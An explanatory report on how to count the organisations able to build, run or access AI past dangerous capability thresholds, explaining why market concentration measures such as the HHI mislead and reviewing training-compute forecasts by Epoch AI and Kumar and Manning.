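# Counting the actors capable of frontier-level AI, and why concentration measures mislead

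## What is being counted

To count the actors capable of frontier-level AI, forecasters in AI governance estimate how many separate decision-makers could build or use a system with a given dangerous capability, and by when. The capability might be a stated level of skill at breaking into computer networks or at helping a novice make a biological weapon. The number affects whether a few developers could agree to hold back such a capability, and whether a regulator could monitor everyone who has it. Market-share figures such as the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of squared market shares, describe how AI sales are distributed, so a company that sells almost nothing barely affects them even if it could build a dangerous system.

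The number of actors capable of frontier-level AI matters because agreement gets harder as it rises. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) predicts that dangerous capabilities will spread to more actors over time, and that this spread will complicate coordination and make accidents and misuse more likely. The count depends heavily on what "build", "use" and "separate" mean.

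### Training and running a model

Today's general-purpose AI systems are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a strength, or weight, stored as a number and set by training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a developer first collects and cleans data. In pre-training, the network processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio while an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, the developer trains the network further with narrower data and rewards for good outputs, which takes less computing power but a lot of human labour. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

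Running a trained model, or inference, requires a copy of the weights and enough chips to process each request. Whoever holds the weights can skip training. Chips still limit what the holder can do, because recent models work through intermediate steps before answering, which takes more computing power per request.

AI researchers call computing resources "compute" and measure a training run by the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps, that it takes. Chips differ in power, so analysts compare stocks of them in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same computing power. *Leading AI companies*, an overview by the research group Epoch AI, converts the roughly 800,000 TPUs (Google's AI chips) that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 to 2 million H100-equivalents.

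Two practices let an actor avoid most of the cost of training. One is downloading open weights, the trained parameters that a model's developer has published for anyone to run and modify. Most such developers withhold their training code and data, as Bengio and colleagues point out, so the recipient gets a finished model without the means to make the next one. The other is distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Some researchers have produced highly capable models this way from as few as 1,000 examples. The teacher has to exist already, so distillation alone cannot surpass the best model available.

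### The frontier and a fixed threshold

The frontier is the best AI performance available at a given date. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines frontier AI by its capabilities, with no fixed figure for size or training compute, and allows the boundary to shift as the technology improves. A count of frontier actors therefore includes only those that keep up as the frontier moves.

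A capability threshold is a fixed level. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each set such thresholds in their safety policies, which require stronger security and tighter release controls for any model that crosses them. Policymakers have used training compute as a proxy: the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and a US executive order set a reporting threshold at 10^26. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), which reviews these rules, objects that they specify what developers must do as capability rises but barely address who else may obtain the capability.

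An invented example shows how far the two counts can diverge. Suppose training a model past some threshold costs $900 million in the first year, and the cost falls by two-thirds every year. Five companies can spend $900 million or more on a training run, and they raise their spending every year. Another seven organisations can spend between $300 million and $900 million, twelve between $100 million and $300 million, and twenty between $33 million and $100 million. These smaller organisations' budgets stay the same.

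| Year | Cost of reaching the threshold | Actors at the frontier | Actors past the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $900 million | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | $300 million | 5 | 12 |
| 3 | $100 million | 5 | 24 |
| 4 | $33 million | 5 | 44 |

Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of cheaper training. Through the access effect, a given level of performance costs less, so more actors can afford it. Through the performance effect, a given budget buys more performance, so the largest spenders move ahead. If f(i, t) is the performance that an investment of i dollars buys in year t, and T is the threshold, then the number of actors past the threshold is the number whose budgets satisfy f(i, t) ≥ T. Because f rises every year, that number cannot fall as long as budgets don't shrink. The frontier is the highest value of f(i, t) that anyone achieves in year t, and the number of other actors close to it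 depends mostly on how unequal budgets are.

This reasoning assumes that everyone shares equally in efficiency gains, but leaders who keep their best methods secret slow the spread. When a task has a performance ceiling, smaller actors catch up and the frontier becomes crowded. Programs that read handwritten digits, for example, have exceeded 99% accuracy since the early 2000s. A fixed threshold can also become less meaningful over time, because leading developers could use stronger models to find and repair software flaws before weaker models can exploit them, but Pilz and colleagues doubted that defenders in biotechnology would have the same advantage.

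Forecasts of real models show the same divergence. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) projected a stable median of 14 to 16 new models a year trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run. It expected the number of models above a fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP to grow by a larger amount each year. Both forecasts count models, and one company can release several.

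*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares the two models on three new cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 represented the frontier among closed models in June 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, performed comparably. Moonshot released it in October and published its weights in November, so the first open-weight model to match that level came about five months after the first model to reach it. Neither model completed the hardest range, so a forecaster who set the threshold there would count neither developer on this evidence.

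### Four classes of actor

An actor can get past a threshold in four ways, and each gives it a different degree of control.

A builder is an organisation that can train a model past the threshold without relying on a rival's model, so it could train a successor even if every other developer withdrew its products. A follower reaches the threshold by training partly on the outputs of another developer's model. It holds its own weights and has the staff and chips to train again, but it still depends on another developer's model, and a rival that blocked the copying would slow it down or stop it.

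An operator can run a model above the threshold, and the model's developer cannot revoke its access, usually because the operator has downloaded open weights. It can remove the safeguards, adapt the model to a new purpose and use it unobserved. Unlike a follower, it cannot train a comparable model, so it must wait for someone else to release a better one.

A hosted user reaches the model through a provider that can monitor or cut off their access. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) places the critical boundary between hosted users and operators. While the weights stay private, a developer can update its filters, watch for suspicious use, revoke an account or shut the whole system down. Once the weights are published, it can do none of this to the copies that others hold. A customer who pays to fine-tune a closed model (adjust it with extra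 training) through the provider's interface is still a hosted user.

Kimi K3.1 Pro shows how quickly people can change class. Outside customers were hosted users from its release in October until its weights were published in November. After that, anyone with enough chips and skill could become an operator, but the number of builders did not change.

An actor's class depends on the capability threshold. The same university laboratory may be a builder for a modest capability, an operator for a stronger one and a hosted user for the strongest. The classes also overlap, since a builder can run its own model on terms nobody else can revoke, which makes it an operator too. Adding up the four totals therefore counts some organisations twice. Operators are the hardest to count. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) warns that open-weight models become difficult to trace once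 different versions spread. Hosting sites can take a model down, which deters casual users, but determined ones can still find a copy elsewhere.

### Able, willing and independent

Having a model is not enough to do harm with it. Zhang breaks an actor's ability into six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, money and the time it can devote to a project. A person who has downloaded the weights of a large model but owns only one laptop lacks the infrastructure. Ability therefore depends on both the actor and the system. Zhang cites Anthropic's admission in February 2026 that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. A model that gives such a programme the help it lacked may still not give an amateur enough.

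Actors who are able to misuse a capability may not be willing to. Bengio and colleagues expect that many users of open-weight models will lack the "skill or incentive" to remove the safeguards. People who lack the skill may acquire it as tools improve, while those who lack only the incentive could act already, and a new government, owner or grievance may be enough to make them want to. The number of able actors is therefore an upper limit on how many would misuse a capability at any one time, and the actual number may be far lower.

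Whether actors are independent depends on who makes their decisions. Two laboratories with the same parent company may each be able to train a dangerous model, but a single board can stop both. Similarly, a thousand users of a hosted model could each misuse it, but its provider can cut them all off. The number of capable organisations can therefore be much larger than the number of separate decision-makers, and an agreement among developers depends on the number of decision-makers.

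### The first lists of projects

The earliest attempts at a systematic list covered projects aiming to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can reason across a wide range of domains. In *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, Baum (2017) tried to identify every active one, using only published information. According to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which Baum directs, the sources included 11 technical surveys, eight years of a specialist journal, seven years of conference proceedings and keyword searches of the web. Baum found 45 projects in 30 countries and presented that total as a lower bound.

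Three years later, in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020) repeated the count with more sources, including the company database Crunchbase and the code-sharing site GitHub. They found 72 projects in 37 countries, 60% more than the original 45. Nearly all of the apparent growth came from the wider search, which also raised the count for 2017 to 70. Six of the projects they added for 2017 had no public presence at the time, so they inferred that about six more might be active but not publicly visible in 2020.

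The list also counted some linked projects separately. OpenAI and Microsoft Research AI appear as two projects although both had ties to Microsoft, as do OpenCog and SingularityNET, although Ben Goertzel led both. Fitzgerald and colleagues recorded these links and took them as a sign of cooperation in the field.

The main weakness is that Fitzgerald and colleagues chose which projects to include by what they were trying to build. They recognised that a project's capacity to build AGI was arguably more important than its size, but they judged that public statements could not reveal capacity and left it to future work. They used size as a rough proxy, and the largest projects had over 100 times the staff of the smallest. They also left out groups working only on deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, unless the group said it was trying to build AGI, because there were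 too many to examine one by one and they would have dominated the results. This was a defensible choice for a study of projects' goals and attitudes to safety.

The survey was badly wrong as a count of capable actors. It included He4o, a GitHub project led by Jia Xiaogang, but excluded Google Brain as "Not sufficiently focused on AGI", although Google Brain researchers had helped invent the transformer, the network design behind most of today's leading models. It also excluded Alibaba because it found no sign of an AGI project there. By August 2025, Alibaba's Qwen models ranked first among open-weight models on Chatbot Arena, a widely used leaderboard.

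## What concentration measures calculate and what they miss

The 2020 survey of AGI projects gave OpenAI and a small GitHub project one entry each. Economists who study competition instead weight each company by its size, usually its share of sales. Their concentration measures are standard and easy to compute, but two industries with the same score can contain very different numbers of organisations able to build a dangerous model.

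### Concentration ratios, the HHI and the effective number

The four-firm concentration ratio is the combined market share of the four largest companies. It cannot tell a balanced market from a lopsided one: four companies with 20% each score 80%, and so do one company with 77% and three with 1% each. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) separates these cases by squaring each company's percentage share, s, before adding:

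HHI = s₁² + s₂² + ... + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index adds up the squares of companies' percentage market shares. It is close to zero in a market of many tiny companies and reaches 10,000 in a monopoly. Four companies with 20% each contribute 1,600 points, while one with 77% and three with 1% each contribute 5,932.

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, uses the HHI to compare every stage of the AI supply chain, from minerals to models. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI makes such different markets comparable because it gives the effective number, which is how many companies of equal size would produce the same score. Akimitsu credits this interpretation to the economist Adelman. An HHI of 2,500 corresponds to four equal companies, however many the market contains.

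The US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission use the HHI to decide which mergers to challenge. Under *Guideline 1* of their 2023 merger guidelines, a market with an HHI above 1,800 is highly concentrated. The agencies presume that a merger harms competition if it raises the index by more than 100 points and either leaves the market above 1,800 or creates a company with over 30% of the market. The merging companies can try to rebut the presumption. When companies with shares a and b merge, the index rises by 2ab, because (a + b)² exceeds a² + b² by that amount. For example, a company with 20% of the market adds 200 points by buying one with 5%.

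The threshold of 1,800 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, above which a market counts as highly concentrated, dates from 1982. The US antitrust agencies raised it to 2,500 in 2010 and returned it to 1,800 in 2023. Five companies with equal market shares score 2,000, just over the current threshold, and six score 1,667.

### How much weight a small actor gets

Ecologists have a similar problem when they ask how many species live in a forest that a few species dominate. Their answer is a family of measures called Hill numbers. If p is each species' share of the total, written as a fraction, the Hill number of order q is

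D(q) = (p₁^q + p₂^q + ... + pₙ^q)^(1/(1−q))

The analyst chooses q, and a higher q gives more weight to the largest shares. When q is 0, every term equals 1, so the result is the number of species present. When q is 2, the outer exponent is −1, so the result is 1 divided by the sum of squared shares, which is the effective number. When q is 1, the exponent would require division by zero, so mathematicians take the limit as q approaches 1, where each species counts in proportion to its share. As q grows without limit, the result approaches 1 divided by the largest share.

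*Entropy and Diversity* (2020), a mathematical treatment of these measures, explains the order-2 number as the average number of pairs one must draw at random, with replacement, to get two individuals of the same species. For AI, each pair is two dollars of training expenditure, and they match if the same company spent both. With an HHI of 2,950, the chance of a match is 29.5%, so it takes an average of 3.4 pairs to get one.

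In a market where one company has a 50% share and fifty others have 1% each, every company adds one to the count at order 0. At order 1, the leader has 50 times the weight of a smaller company, and at order 2 it has 2,500 times. The leader adds 2,500 points to the HHI and the other fifty add 50 in total, so the effective number is 3.9 in a market of 51 companies.

Giving small companies little weight makes sense for a merger regulator, because a company with 1% of sales has little influence over prices. But a forecaster of dangerous capabilities has to count that company in full if it can train a model past the threshold. An order 0 measure does this, but it also counts participants far below the threshold.

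### One index, different numbers of actors

Suppose five companies have training budgets of $40, $30, $20, $5 and $5 million, and training a model past some capability threshold costs $10 million. The budgets total $100 million, so each company's budget in millions is also its percentage share, and the HHI is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 25 + 25 = 2,950. Three companies can reach the threshold.

If every company quadruples its budget, their shares and the HHI stay the same. But the two smallest companies now have 20 each, so all five can reach the threshold.

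Suppose next that the five budgets become 900, 400, 100, 50 and 50, and that ten newcomers arrive with 10 each. The leader then has 56% of the 1,600 total. The HHI rises to about 3,852, which a regulator would read as rising concentration, even though fifteen companies can now reach the threshold.

| | Starting budgets | All budgets quadrupled | Leader pulls ahead, ten enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending ($ million) | 100 | 400 | 1,600 |
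| Four-firm ratio | 95% | 95% | 91% |
| HHI | 2,950 | 2,950 | 3,852 |
| Hill number, order 0 (all companies) | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Hill number, order 1 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| Hill number, order 2 (effective number) | 3.4 | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| Hill number, infinite order | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| Companies past the threshold | 3 | 5 | 15 |

Together, the ten newcomers contribute 3.9 points to the HHI of 3,852, while the leader contributes 3,164. As the newcomers arrive and the leader pulls ahead, the four-firm ratio falls but the HHI rises, so the standard measures differ on whether concentration has increased. The effective number can also exceed the number of capable actors. At the starting budgets it is 3.4, but only three companies can reach the threshold.

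A company's share is its budget divided by the total, so multiplying every budget by the same amount leaves every share unchanged. Any concentration measure that uses only shares therefore gives the same result before and after, even if the number of capable companies changes.

Concentration measures omit the size of the market relative to the cost of the capability. If total spending is B and reaching the threshold costs T, a company is capable when its share is at least T/B. That cutoff is 10% at the starting budgets, 2.5% after they quadruple and 0.6% once the newcomers arrive. As total spending grows or the capability gets cheaper, the cutoff falls. The companies near it then have smaller shares, and the HHI is least sensitive to small shares.

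Market shares in the early chatbot market gave little sign of how widely capability had spread. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) reports that products built on OpenAI's GPT-4 series received 69% of spending on generative AI at the end of 2023. By November 2024, 16 laboratories had models that ranked above the original GPT-4 on the LMSYS leaderboard, where people vote between two models' answers to the same request. OpenAI still had a large lead in users and revenue, and some of the 16 may have been followers rather than builders. Even so, a capability that one company had in March 2023 had spread to many within 20 months.

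### Different shares give different answers

Published HHIs for AI models run from under 400 to over 5,000, because analysts calculate shares of different things.

Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, estimated that the index for companies selling access to language models fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, and the four-firm ratio from about 95% to 81%. OpenAI's share fell from 65% to 34%, while the Chinese developer DeepSeek went from zero to 13% within 18 months. The direction is plausible, but the levels deserve little trust because the datasets Du lists cover prices and training runs, not market shares. Du describes the 2026 market as moderately concentrated, which is true by the 2010 thresholds, but it is still highly concentrated by the current ones.

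Akimitsu used traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to models from many companies. No provider had as much as a fifth of that traffic in July 2026, and the HHI was 1,149. These figures probably make the market look more fragmented than it is. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues considered using OpenRouter data for *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) but decided against it, because OpenRouter has a limited range of users and models and its figures favour models that customers cannot easily reach elsewhere. The data also leave out large companies' direct purchases from OpenAI or Google.

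A third approach is to count business relationships. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, used a language model to extract partnerships, investments and supply deals from over 13,000 public documents. The part of their network that concerns AI models contains 1,204 companies and has an effective number of 27.6. They began their searches from 36 large model providers, so coverage is best around those companies. They expect revenue shares would show more concentration, because a relationship counts the same whether it is worth a thousand dollars or a billion.

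| Source | What the shares divide | Period | HHI | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cen and colleagues | Relationships involving AI models, by company | Nov 2022 to Oct 2026 | about 360 | 27.6 |
| Akimitsu | Frontier models released, by developer | 2025 | about 490 | about 20 |
| Akimitsu | OpenRouter traffic, by provider | July 2026 | 1,149 | 8.7 |
| Du | Market share, by seller | Early 2026 | 2,086 | 4.8 |
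| Akimitsu | Frontier models released, by country | 2026 to July | 5,539 | 1.8 |

The last row uses the same kind of data as the second but treats each country as a single actor. Akimitsu calls the 2026 figure provisional because it covers only 23 models. In 2025, the last full year, Chinese organisations released 79 of 164 frontier models and American ones 68, which puts the index for countries a little above 4,000. Whether the industry is fragmented or close to a duopoly therefore depends on whether companies or governments make the decisions.

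Trends can also depend on the measure. Cen and colleagues tracked their whole network in three-month periods from December 2022 to June 2026. The number of companies rose. Two measures of inequality also rose, after a dip in the first year: the share of relationships held by the top tenth of companies, and the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone is equal and 1 when one actor has everything. Cen and colleagues conclude that concentration is rising, but the effective number also trended upward, which means that the HHI was falling. As Longpre and colleagues explain, the HHI mostly reflects the leaders, while the Gini coefficient covers everyone. The two can therefore move in opposite directions when many tiny companies enter, because the newcomers make the whole population more unequal and, if anything, slightly reduce the leaders' shares.

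The US Department of Justice allows American regulators to count significant competitors instead of relying on market shares when shares are hard to measure or a wide gap separates the main competitors from smaller rivals. This count is closer to what a forecaster needs, although "significant" still refers to the market rather than to what a company could build.

### Free models, secret projects and shared owners

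Revenue shares leave out models that people can copy for free. When Korinek and Vipra compiled the 2023 figures, Meta's Llama models earned no revenue because Meta gave away the weights. People who had downloaded Llama could run it without Meta's permission, but the spending data did not count them.

Downloads are one alternative measure. Longpre and colleagues analysed 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open weights, between June 2020 and August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day and, for most trends, only downloads within a year of a model's creation, because automated software keeps downloading old models that nobody uses. Google, Meta and OpenAI had between 40% and 60% of downloads before late 2022. Developers outside the top twenty then increased their share from about 20% to more than half. Some of these developers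 had trained no models from scratch; Longpre and colleagues describe a growing layer of intermediaries that compress, adapt and repackage other developers' models. The shares therefore depend on whether a download of an adapted model is counted towards the adapter or the original developer.

Download shares include models that earn nothing, but they measure popularity, not availability. A model with 0.1% of downloads is available to as many people as one with 10%. A model's popularity can also fall while the number of people holding a copy keeps growing. According to *State of AI* (2026), a study of OpenRouter traffic, two DeepSeek models handled over half of the text that open models processed there in late 2024. A year later no open model had more than a quarter, but everyone who had downloaded the DeepSeek models could still run them.

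Concentration measures based on revenue, downloads or public usage miss secret projects. A government laboratory could train a model for its own cyber-operations without changing any of these figures. Cen and colleagues acknowledge that public documents omit private deals, so even a map of relationships has this gap. A company can also limit who uses a model, which makes the model's share of use a poor guide to what the company can do. In a 2026 policy brief, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, cites Anthropic's decision to restrict its Mythos models to a select group of companies on cybersecurity grounds.

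Shared owners and suppliers cause the opposite error, because companies that look separate may depend on one decision. In 2023, products built on GPT-4 received 69% of spending, with 39% going to OpenAI's own products and 30% to Microsoft's. Treating the two companies as one reduces a count of actors by one, but it raises their contribution to the HHI from 2,421 points to 4,761. That increase of 2,340 points (2 × 39 × 30) is more than the threshold for a highly concentrated market.

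Korinek and Vipra listed many such ties in 2024. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, had invested in its rival Anthropic, as had Amazon. Microsoft and Nvidia had both invested in OpenAI, Inflection AI and Mistral. Alibaba and Tencent had both invested in Moonshot and Baichuan. A minority stake rarely gives an investor the power to stop a training run, so it would be wrong to merge all these companies into a few groups. The terms are often unclear even to people who follow them. Cen and colleagues found 31 documents from February 2026 about Nvidia's investment in OpenAI, with reported amounts ranging from roughly $20 billion to $100 billion.

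Dependence on a common supplier affects how many builders there will be in the future more than how many actors are past the threshold today. Nvidia supplied chips to all the leading developers in 2023 and could have slowed their next models by cutting them off, but it could not have taken back the models they already had.

Market data miss some capable actors because of free models and secret projects, and overstate how many are independent because of shared ownership. The sizes of these errors are unrelated, so no standard factor can correct an HHI, and each error has to be estimated separately.

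### More developers, few suppliers

The OECD's brief shows the number of developers growing while chips still come from very few suppliers. The number of developers working on language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026, and the number of available models rose from 22 to 453. Du estimates that the effective number of sellers rose from 3.1 in early 2024 to 4.8 in early 2026, an increase of about half, while the number of developers grew fivefold.

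The OECD also tracked a price-performance frontier, the best model available at each price. Over three years the number of developers with a model on it rose from 2 to 8, and most models stayed on it for only a few months before a rival displaced them. Almost all the leading models came from the United States or China.

Neither figure measures the number of capable actors. The OECD applied no capability threshold, so the 47 include developers whose best model would fall short of any dangerous level. The 8 can include a developer whose model is fairly weak but the best at its price, and leave out one whose model is very strong but slightly overpriced. The figures do show that entry has been easy enough for the number of developers to grow quickly, and that several companies can compete near the top.

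Further up the supply chain there are far fewer companies. The OECD's figures for 2023 give Nvidia 90% of the market for graphics processors, the chips that most developers use to train models, and the three largest cloud providers 74% of theirs. Akimitsu's are more recent:

| Stage | Largest share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Model use (OpenRouter) | 19%, one provider | 1,149 |
| Cloud computing | 63%, three companies | 1,410 |
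| High-bandwidth memory for AI chips | about 57%, one company | 4,174 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 90%, TSMC | 8,100 |
| Machines for printing the most advanced chips | 100%, ASML | about 10,000 |

Akimitsu gives no index for AI chips, but one company supplies about 86% of them, and that share alone would add almost 7,400 points to an index. Cloud computing is a less clear case because the OECD treats it as structurally concentrated, but Akimitsu's 2025 index of 1,410 is below the American threshold. Three companies hold most of the market, but with an index that low, none of them can have more than about 38% of it.

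A few suppliers can easily coexist with many developers, because a developer with enough money can buy or rent a small part of what chip factories and data centres produce without owning either. The OECD adds that open-source models have lowered the cost of entry and put pressure on the leaders' prices. A developer with well under 1% of the world's computing power may still have plenty to build a capability that has become cheap.

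### The case that the market will concentrate

Korinek and Vipra described the market for models in November 2024 as fiercely competitive, but argued that the technology pushes it towards concentration, partly because of its costs. Training a general-purpose model is a large fixed cost. One estimate put the computing bill for Google's Gemini Ultra at $130 million in 2023. Adapting the model to a new use adds a smaller fixed cost, and running it for one more customer costs very little. The company with the most customers therefore has the lowest average cost. One model can also draft letters, check code and plan holidays, so a company that sells in many industries can spread the fixed cost further than a specialist.

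Spending on computing for the leading models had been growing about threefold a year. Korinek and Vipra argue that this shrinks the number of developers that a market of a given size can support. Suppose the developers of one generation of models can earn a combined $12 billion after running costs, and a competitive model costs $1 billion to train, so twelve developers can break even. If training then costs $3 billion and earnings stay the same, only four can. If earnings also triple, twelve can break even again. Korinek and Vipra do not claim to know whether training costs or earnings will grow faster.

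Korinek and Vipra also expect early leads to widen. Users stay with products they know, and their conversations supply data for improving the next model. The economist Joshua Gans has replied that a lagging company can catch up if extra data quickly becomes less useful, and Korinek and Vipra agree that user data is not the main source of better models. Their more distinctive argument describes an "intelligence feedback loop", in which a laboratory with better models uses them to write code and do research, and so builds the next model faster than its rivals. Unless progress gets harder at the same rate, the leader moves further ahead with each generation and may become a monopoly.

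Korinek and Vipra are also concerned about vertical integration. Google designs its own AI chips, runs a cloud business, trains models and puts them into Gmail. A company with a strong position at one stage can refuse to supply rivals at the next, or give its own products better terms. When Korinek and Vipra wrote, Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and was also developing competing models. The partnership is no longer exclusive, according to press reports from April 2026 in the dataset of Cen and colleagues.

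The evidence since 2024 only partly supports the idea that the market is tipping towards one winner. Tipping should have reduced the number of developers on the price-performance frontier each year, but the OECD found more of them. Anyone with enough money could also enter at the top, as Elon Musk's xAI showed by reaching third place on the LMSYS leaderboard within 17 months of its founding. But the OECD still expects the risks to intensify, and its data don't cover the intelligence feedback loop, which would show up first in models that laboratories use internally.

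Korinek and Vipra's argument mainly concerns how many companies can stay at the frontier and make money there. A company that leaves the frontier keeps the weights it has trained and, for a while, the staff who trained them, so it still counts as having passed any threshold it has already reached. The number of builders falls when another company absorbs the team, which can happen without a formal merger. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the co-founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI in exchange for a $650 million licensing deal. Amazon made a similar arrangement with Adept, and Google did so with Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra suggest that the rising cost of staying at the frontier was an important reason for these deals.

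A runaway leader could reduce the number of capable actors more drastically if it used its advantage to stop others from training or running models. Korinek and Vipra warn that control of AI able to do any cognitive work would bring unprecedented political and economic power. If a leader did block others, concentration would determine how many capable actors there were. Otherwise, market share and capability can move in opposite directions for years.

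### Where concentration measures are the right tool

The HHI still suits questions in which an actor's influence depends on its size, such as pricing. A company with 60% of a market can often raise its prices without losing many customers, and ten companies with 0.5% each cannot stop it.

Even there, the index needs careful interpretation. Akimitsu recounts the economist Carl Shapiro's warning that high concentration may mean only that efficient companies have won customers. The result also depends on how the market's boundaries are drawn. One study found that concentration in American product markets rose nationally between 1990 and 2014 but fell locally. Akimitsu argues that the index works well when customers have no close substitute for the product, as with ASML's machines.

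Political influence also depends on size. The economist Luigi Zingales, on whose work Akimitsu draws, argues that market power gives a company the means and the motive to seek political power, which it can then use to protect its market. A government worried about this should care far more about one developer with half the industry's revenue than about fifty with 1% each.

Akimitsu adds a calculation that shows what sort of harm to expect from a supply bottleneck. If an input makes up a fraction θ of a product's cost, a 1% rise in its price raises the product's cost by θ%. China produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in chips, so the HHI for countries is 9,804. Gallium is a negligible part of a chip's cost, so even a very large price rise would barely affect chip buyers, but losing the supply could halt production. China put gallium exports under licence in 2023 and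 banned sales to the United States in 2024. A high HHI at this stage identifies a supplier that could hold back everyone downstream, which is why governments treat chip supply as a policy tool.

An actor's size can also matter for misuse. Only actors with a great deal of computing power can carry out an attack that relies on running a million copies of a model at once, so a measure that gives the largest actors more weight is reasonable for that danger. But if a single successful use would be catastrophic, the smallest capable actor matters as much as the largest.

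In the worked example with fifteen capable companies, a pact between the two largest to hold back a capability would cover 81% of all training budgets. The other thirteen companies could still train a model with that capability.

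## Forecasting how many models pass a training-compute threshold

Counting capable actors requires a fixed threshold, and outsiders can estimate whether a model passes one based on training compute. In spring 2025, Epoch AI forecast how many models would pass a given number of FLOP, and so did Kumar and Manning. Both forecasts started from Epoch AI's database of notable models, which includes a model if it set a new state of the art, has over 1,000 citations, had over a million monthly users, cost over $1 million to train or was historically important. Because both forecasts are affected by the same gaps in the database, agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasts would be.

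### Epoch AI's forecast

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) uses six inputs. Three of them determine the size of each year's largest training run: the cost of the computing cluster, the computing power that a dollar of hardware buys, and the length of the run. For example, xAI's first Colossus cluster cost about $4 billion. If each H100 chip costs $36,000 with its servers and networking, which is the middle of Epoch AI's range, that buys about 111,000 chips. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second, or 40% of its peak, a 100-day run uses 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3, which xAI trained on this cluster, used 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP.

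The other three inputs determine how many models fall at each level below the largest run. They are the number of notable models released in a year, the number that use more than a tenth of the largest run's compute, and the historical spread of models below the leader. To estimate the spread, Epoch AI fitted a trend line to the compute of models released between 2010 and 2024, measured how far each model lay from the line, and rescaled the results so that the largest run equals 1. It then adjusted the top of this distribution to match the chosen number of models above a tenth of the largest run. Finally, it drew a year's worth of models at random and counted those above the threshold.

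Epoch AI ran three scenarios. The median scenario extends past trends, in which the compute used in the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year, the number of notable models grows 18% a year, and the number trained with nearly as much compute as the largest run grows 11% a year. In the conservative scenario, developers finish the clusters they are already building and then stop raising their spending. In the aggressive scenario, investors become convinced that AI will soon automate much of the economy, and many developers stay close to the leader.

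| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models released in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Of these, models above a tenth of the largest run | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 |
| Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

In the median scenario, the total number of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP is about 10 at the start of 2026, 30 a year later, 80 by 2028 and over 200 by the start of 2030.

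The inputs that most affect the forecast change over time. In 2025 only a model near the frontier could exceed 10^26 FLOP, so the number of models above that threshold depended heavily on how many developers kept up with the leader. By 2030 a training run of that size is about average for a notable model, so the total number of models matters far more.

Epoch AI also checked whether the world could power all this training. The median scenario needs about 50 gigawatts in 2030, half of what Epoch AI expected all AI data centres to have by then. The aggressive scenario needs about 700 gigawatts, even after Epoch AI cut the cost of that scenario's largest cluster from $2 trillion to $1 trillion. Epoch AI considers it plausible but unlikely. Epoch AI has since estimated that a single data centre, built by Amazon for Anthropic at New Carlisle, has a capital cost of $35 billion, already more than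 the conservative scenario allows for in 2030.

### Kumar and Manning's forecast

Kumar and Manning start with the total compute used for AI worldwide and divide it up. They assume this total grows 4.1-fold a year, a weighted average of the 6.3-fold annual growth in their historical data on training compute and the 3.4-fold growth forecast by the researcher Romeo Dean. They give Dean's forecast three times the weight. They allot 40% of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to experiments, running models for customers, and other uses.

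They then divide the training compute among models of different sizes. If m is a model's size as a fraction of the year's largest run, models of size m or smaller receive a share

A(m) = m^k

of the year's training compute. The exponent k was between 0.9 and 1.1 in most past years. When k is 1, models smaller than a tenth of the largest run receive a tenth of the compute, which leaves 90% for the models within a factor of ten of the leader. The next tenfold band down receives 9%, and the one below that 0.9%. The simulation fills each band with randomly drawn models until it has spent the band's compute. Kumar and Manning ran it 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs.

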